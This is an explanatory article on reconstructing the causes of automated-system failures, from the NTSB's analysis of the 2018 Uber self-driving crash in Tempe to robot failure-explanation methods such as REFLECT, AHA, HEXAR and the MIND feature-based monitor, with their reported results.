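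## Explaining a failure afterwards, from a fatal crash to a dropped object

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, published its findings 20 months later. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains the crash almost second by second.

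### The last six seconds

The car carried a laser scanner (lidar), radars and cameras. The software put every detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. The software gave objects classed as "other" no goal, so it treated them as standing still.

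| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
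| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. The radar detected her when the car was about 350 feet away, which left plenty of room to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it erased the record of her sideways movement. When it kept her in the vehicle or bicycle class long enough to use her positions again, it assumed she would follow the lane. No sensor or system reported a fault during the trip.

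The one-second delay in braking was also deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software waited for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the wait, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

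We can estimate the effect of the delay from the recorded speeds. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s), when the software recognised the emergency. Stopping at the software's maximum of 7 m/s² takes v²/2a = 19.3²/14, or about 27 metres, so a collision was unavoidable under that limit. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from that moment would still have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have hit her at over 30 mph even without the delay.

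The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events. The tablet's records showed no such use, and a video service's records showed that her phone had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

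### Decisions made months earlier

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its system switched on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre ran a physical test with a dummy and a bicycle, in which a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

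About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the videos. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software did not include this as a possible goal for pedestrians.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Which factor is called "the cause" depends partly on what the explanation is for. The agency's task is to prevent further accidents, and it addressed its recommendations to regulators, Arizona, an association of state vehicle authorities and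 Uber.

A heatmap for any single moment would have left out most of this. The software wrongly classified her as a vehicle at 5.6 seconds, but that would have done little harm if it had kept using her earlier positions. The classifications mattered because of the rule for discarding those positions, and the delay mattered because the software recognised the danger late. Both mattered more because nobody was watching the road.

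Uber also simulated the crash with software from six months later. The newer software detected Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. This supports the explanation, but Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation doesn't show which change was enough to prevent the crash.

### What the investigators could read

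Investigators could explain the crash because the software worked in separate stages that recorded their results under readable names. They could see the class, the predicted path and the planned response at each moment, and compare them with the design rules. They also needed Uber's help. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company supplied a data summary and a playback of the sensor information, and its chief of staff for self-driving belonged to the investigating group.

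These logs record that the class changed from "vehicle" to "other" and back, but not what in the sensor data led to each choice. The NTSB attributes the failure to recognise a pedestrian partly to the missing crosswalk, but the crosswalk rule it describes concerns a pedestrian's goal, which the software assigned after choosing a class. The NTSB explains in detail how the stages worked together, but gives little information about how the perception stage chose a class.

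If one network had mapped camera images directly to a path, that gap would have covered nearly the whole system. A recorder could still have stored the images, the speed and the planned path. Investigators would have seen that the car planned to drive on, but found no entry for "bicycle, standing still" and no written rule about discarding positions. They could have rerun the network on altered images or probed its activations, as researchers did in the cases above, but this takes longer and the results are harder to interpret. Even if the network had written out reasons while driving, they might not have influenced its path. Such a network might well have avoided this crash, since it needn't discard an object's past movement when its label changes, but its other failures would have been harder to explain.

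### What a car must now record

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. They include UN Regulation 185, which requires cars to carry a data storage system. *ADS* (2026), from the regulation-tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, describes a correction to the draft from that April. The correction required camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event, such as a collision, to seven seconds after it. The drafters amended the recording requirements again before adoption, so the final details may differ.

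Seven seconds of data would have covered the Tempe crash from the first detection onwards. GlobalAutoRegs also lists the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a collision, and time-stamped events such as the system being switched on or off, leaving the conditions it is designed for, or responding to a fault. Its summary doesn't mention object classes or predicted paths, the entries that showed the Tempe car's system had discarded positions.

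A car that never computes such entries would have trouble complying with a rule that required them. The law firm Sidley notes that a draft of the accompanying global technical regulation prescribes no particular technology. The draft does require the system to aim to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision. Uber's software did not brake hard to do this.

A recorder in a car would not show why a company removed the second operator. The regulation covers such decisions separately, by requiring manufacturers to have a safety management system and to demonstrate that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Future investigators may therefore have better records of company decisions than of what happened inside a driving network.

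### Writing the account automatically

A robot that drops a pot doesn't justify a 20-month investigation, so researchers have tried to produce similar accounts automatically. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, convert a robot's sensor history into text and have a language model, GPT-4, look for the failure:

1. For each moment, a program lists the relevant objects, their states and positions, and any sound, such as something falling.
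2. It keeps the moments at which something changed, and makes a shorter list of the situation at the end of each subgoal.
3. GPT-4 checks the subgoals in order. If one has failed, it receives the events up to that point and explains the cause.
4. If every subgoal succeeded but the task failed, GPT-4 looks for a mistake in the plan.

In one simulated task, a robot had to boil water. The check at 44 seconds showed that the pot was not on the stove. There had been a falling sound at 36 seconds, and the gripper was empty afterwards, so GPT-4 explained that the robot had dropped the pot on the way. In another failure, every step succeeded, but the plan had the robot put the pot on the fourth burner and turn on the second.

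The team tested the method on 100 deliberately caused failures in simulation and 30 failures with a real robot arm. Human judges decided whether each explanation was correct and informative.

| Type of failure | Correct explanation | Correct time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, in carrying out the plan | 88.4% | 96.0% |
| Simulated, in the plan itself | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Real arm, in carrying out the plan | 68.8% | 93.8% |
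| Real arm, in the plan itself | 78.6% | 78.6% |

In simulation, the program received the correct identity and state of every object, but in the real-world tests it relied on imperfect detectors. Without sound, the share of the real arm's execution failures that it explained correctly fell from 68.8% to 50.0%, a difference of about three cases in this small set. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) compares a later system for narrating a robot's actions with REFLECT, but without sound, because the robot had no microphone.

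The explanations also helped correct failures. In simulation, a language model given the explanation wrote a plan that completed the task after 79.1% of execution failures, compared with 41.9% without it. This is better evidence than the judges' approval alone, because a wrong explanation would often have led to a wrong correction.

In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) trained a model to explain failures directly from images. They altered successful simulated demonstrations so that they failed in one of seven ways. The gripper might fail to close, lose its hold, move to the wrong position, turn by the wrong angle or not turn at all, or the robot might do things in the wrong order or handle the wrong object. This produced 49,000 image-question pairs with known answers, such as "No, the robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle", from 79 tasks.

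AHA scored 10.3% higher than the next best model, GPT-4o with worked examples, across several measures and three datasets outside its training data. When three other robot systems used AHA's feedback to improve their rewards, plans or checks, their success rates were on average 21.4% higher than with GPT-4 models. Because the team caused every training failure, the answers AHA learned from are more reliable than guesses people make from a recording. But real failures may combine several of the seven types or fit none of them.

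### What happened and why the policy did it

REFLECT and AHA both explain what went wrong in the world. In REFLECT's real-world tests, a person steered the arm to imitate an autonomous robot, so there was no trained policy whose reasons could be explained. The explanation "the robot dropped the pot" was as good as it would have been for an autonomous arm. The failures in AHA's training data likewise came from edited movements, not from a policy's decisions.

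The difference matters when someone wants to prevent the next failure. Suppose an arm told to pick up salad dressing picks up soup instead. AHA could correctly report that the arm picked up the wrong object, but the policy may have confused the two bottles, ignored the instruction or repeated a movement to a familiar place. A better camera might help if the policy confused the bottles, but it wouldn't help if the policy repeated a familiar movement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that REFLECT works less well for failures of low-level control, because its summaries of objects and positions are too coarse to describe them.

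### A separate explainer for each part

When a robot has separate modules, an explanation can draw on what each one recorded. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each module of a home-assistance robot its own explainer. For example, a language model reads the navigation logs, and a causal model explains why a request for human help failed. A selector first checks whether the plan was invalid or a skill failed, and if so uses the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the user's question.

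The researchers staged 20 situations, such as blocking the robot's way or leaving it plugged into its charger. Each situation had three versions of the task, with three questions per version, which gave 180 explanations per method.

| Method | Found the root cause | Included a false statement | Fully accurate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All explainers, answers merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
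| One language model with all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

Extra information often made the answers worse. When the robot was plugged in, HEXAR correctly answered that charging disables navigation. The merged version gave the same reason but also reported a nonexistent fault in the plan. HEXAR chose the wrong explainer only once, when a user asked why the robot hadn't gone to the living room. The planner had left out that trip, but the selector chose the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information.

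Three of the researchers graded the answers themselves, though without knowing which method had produced them. The situations also suited the selector, because each had one main cause in one module. The Tempe crash had no such single cause, so an answer from the braking module alone would have described the one-second delay but left out the discarded positions. HEXAR's design allows several explainers to answer together, but the tested version always used only one, and the comparison method made most of its false statements when merging answers.

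### Looking for the failure inside the policy

A vision-language-action model has no modules with readable logs. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to create a substitute for these logs from a policy's activations. Their method, MIND, uses a sparse autoencoder like those described earlier and names its features by a fixed rule. The names include states, such as "bowl grasped", and decisions, such as "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the name is accurate at least 90% of the times the feature is active, and the team then tests the name on new rollouts.

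In this study, two autoencoders trained from different random starts on OpenVLA's activations shared 81% to 83% of their named features. These features were much more stable than the top-ranked features in Jin and colleagues' study, though the two studies selected features differently.

A monitor records how long and how often each named feature is active, and combines these numbers into a failure score:

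s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here, s is the current score, zⱼ is one of the recorded numbers, and wⱼ is its learned weight. The bars mark averages over successful rollouts. Each term shows how much one number has raised the score, so the program can list the concepts that contributed most to an alarm. A language model then turns the list into a short note.

When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. MIND reports an early decision to close if the feature for "gripper closing next" is active and the one for "gripper near bowl" is not. The inactive feature is weak evidence, because a feature needs to be active in only 5% of the moments when a fact is true to be named after that fact. The policy could therefore represent the bowl as near without activating the "gripper near bowl" feature.

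The table compares this monitor with one that uses all the activations. The score is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed rollout a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Policy and tasks | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
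| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Limiting the monitor to named features therefore only slightly reduces its performance. For π0.5 in simulation, it caught 99% of failures, typically ten steps after the attempt had gone wrong, and raised false alarms in 3% of successful rollouts. On the real robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to learn from. The best of several variants caught 8 of 11 failures with the pot and lid and raised one false alarm in eight successes.

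The explanations were much less successful than the alarms. The note's failure type matched the simulator's record in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and the note named the right type in 3 of the 8 real failures with the pot and lid that the team could score. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the phases that distinguish one type of failure from another.

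The simulator's label is also an imperfect standard for judging explanations of the policy, because it records what happened in the world, not what the policy represented. If a policy wrongly represents a bowl as grasped and carries nothing to the plate, a note that reports a grasp is marked wrong even though it describes the policy correctly. A low score therefore neither refutes nor supports the notes as explanations of the policy. The language model's answers matched the record of active features 85% to 89% of the time for OpenVLA, which shows only that the model summarised the record fairly well.

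The team tested individual features in simulation by holding one at a high value while OpenVLA controlled the arm. For 12 of 14 directions of movement, this raised the share of steps in the direction the feature was named for from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random directions in the model's activations had almost no effect. In π0.5, the feature for moving forward along one axis made the arm move backwards, lowering the share of forward steps from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name still identifies the right quantity, since directions found by supervised probes had the same reversed effect. But the feature is a poor guide for a user who wants to know why the arm moved, because it accompanies forward movement and causes backward movement.

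None of these interventions tested the explanation of a particular failure. For the gripper that closed too early, researchers could restart the same rollout in the simulator and block the decision to close until the gripper reached the bowl. If the arm then grasped the bowl, closing too early caused the failure. If the arm stopped in the same wrong place, the policy had probably misjudged where the bowl was.
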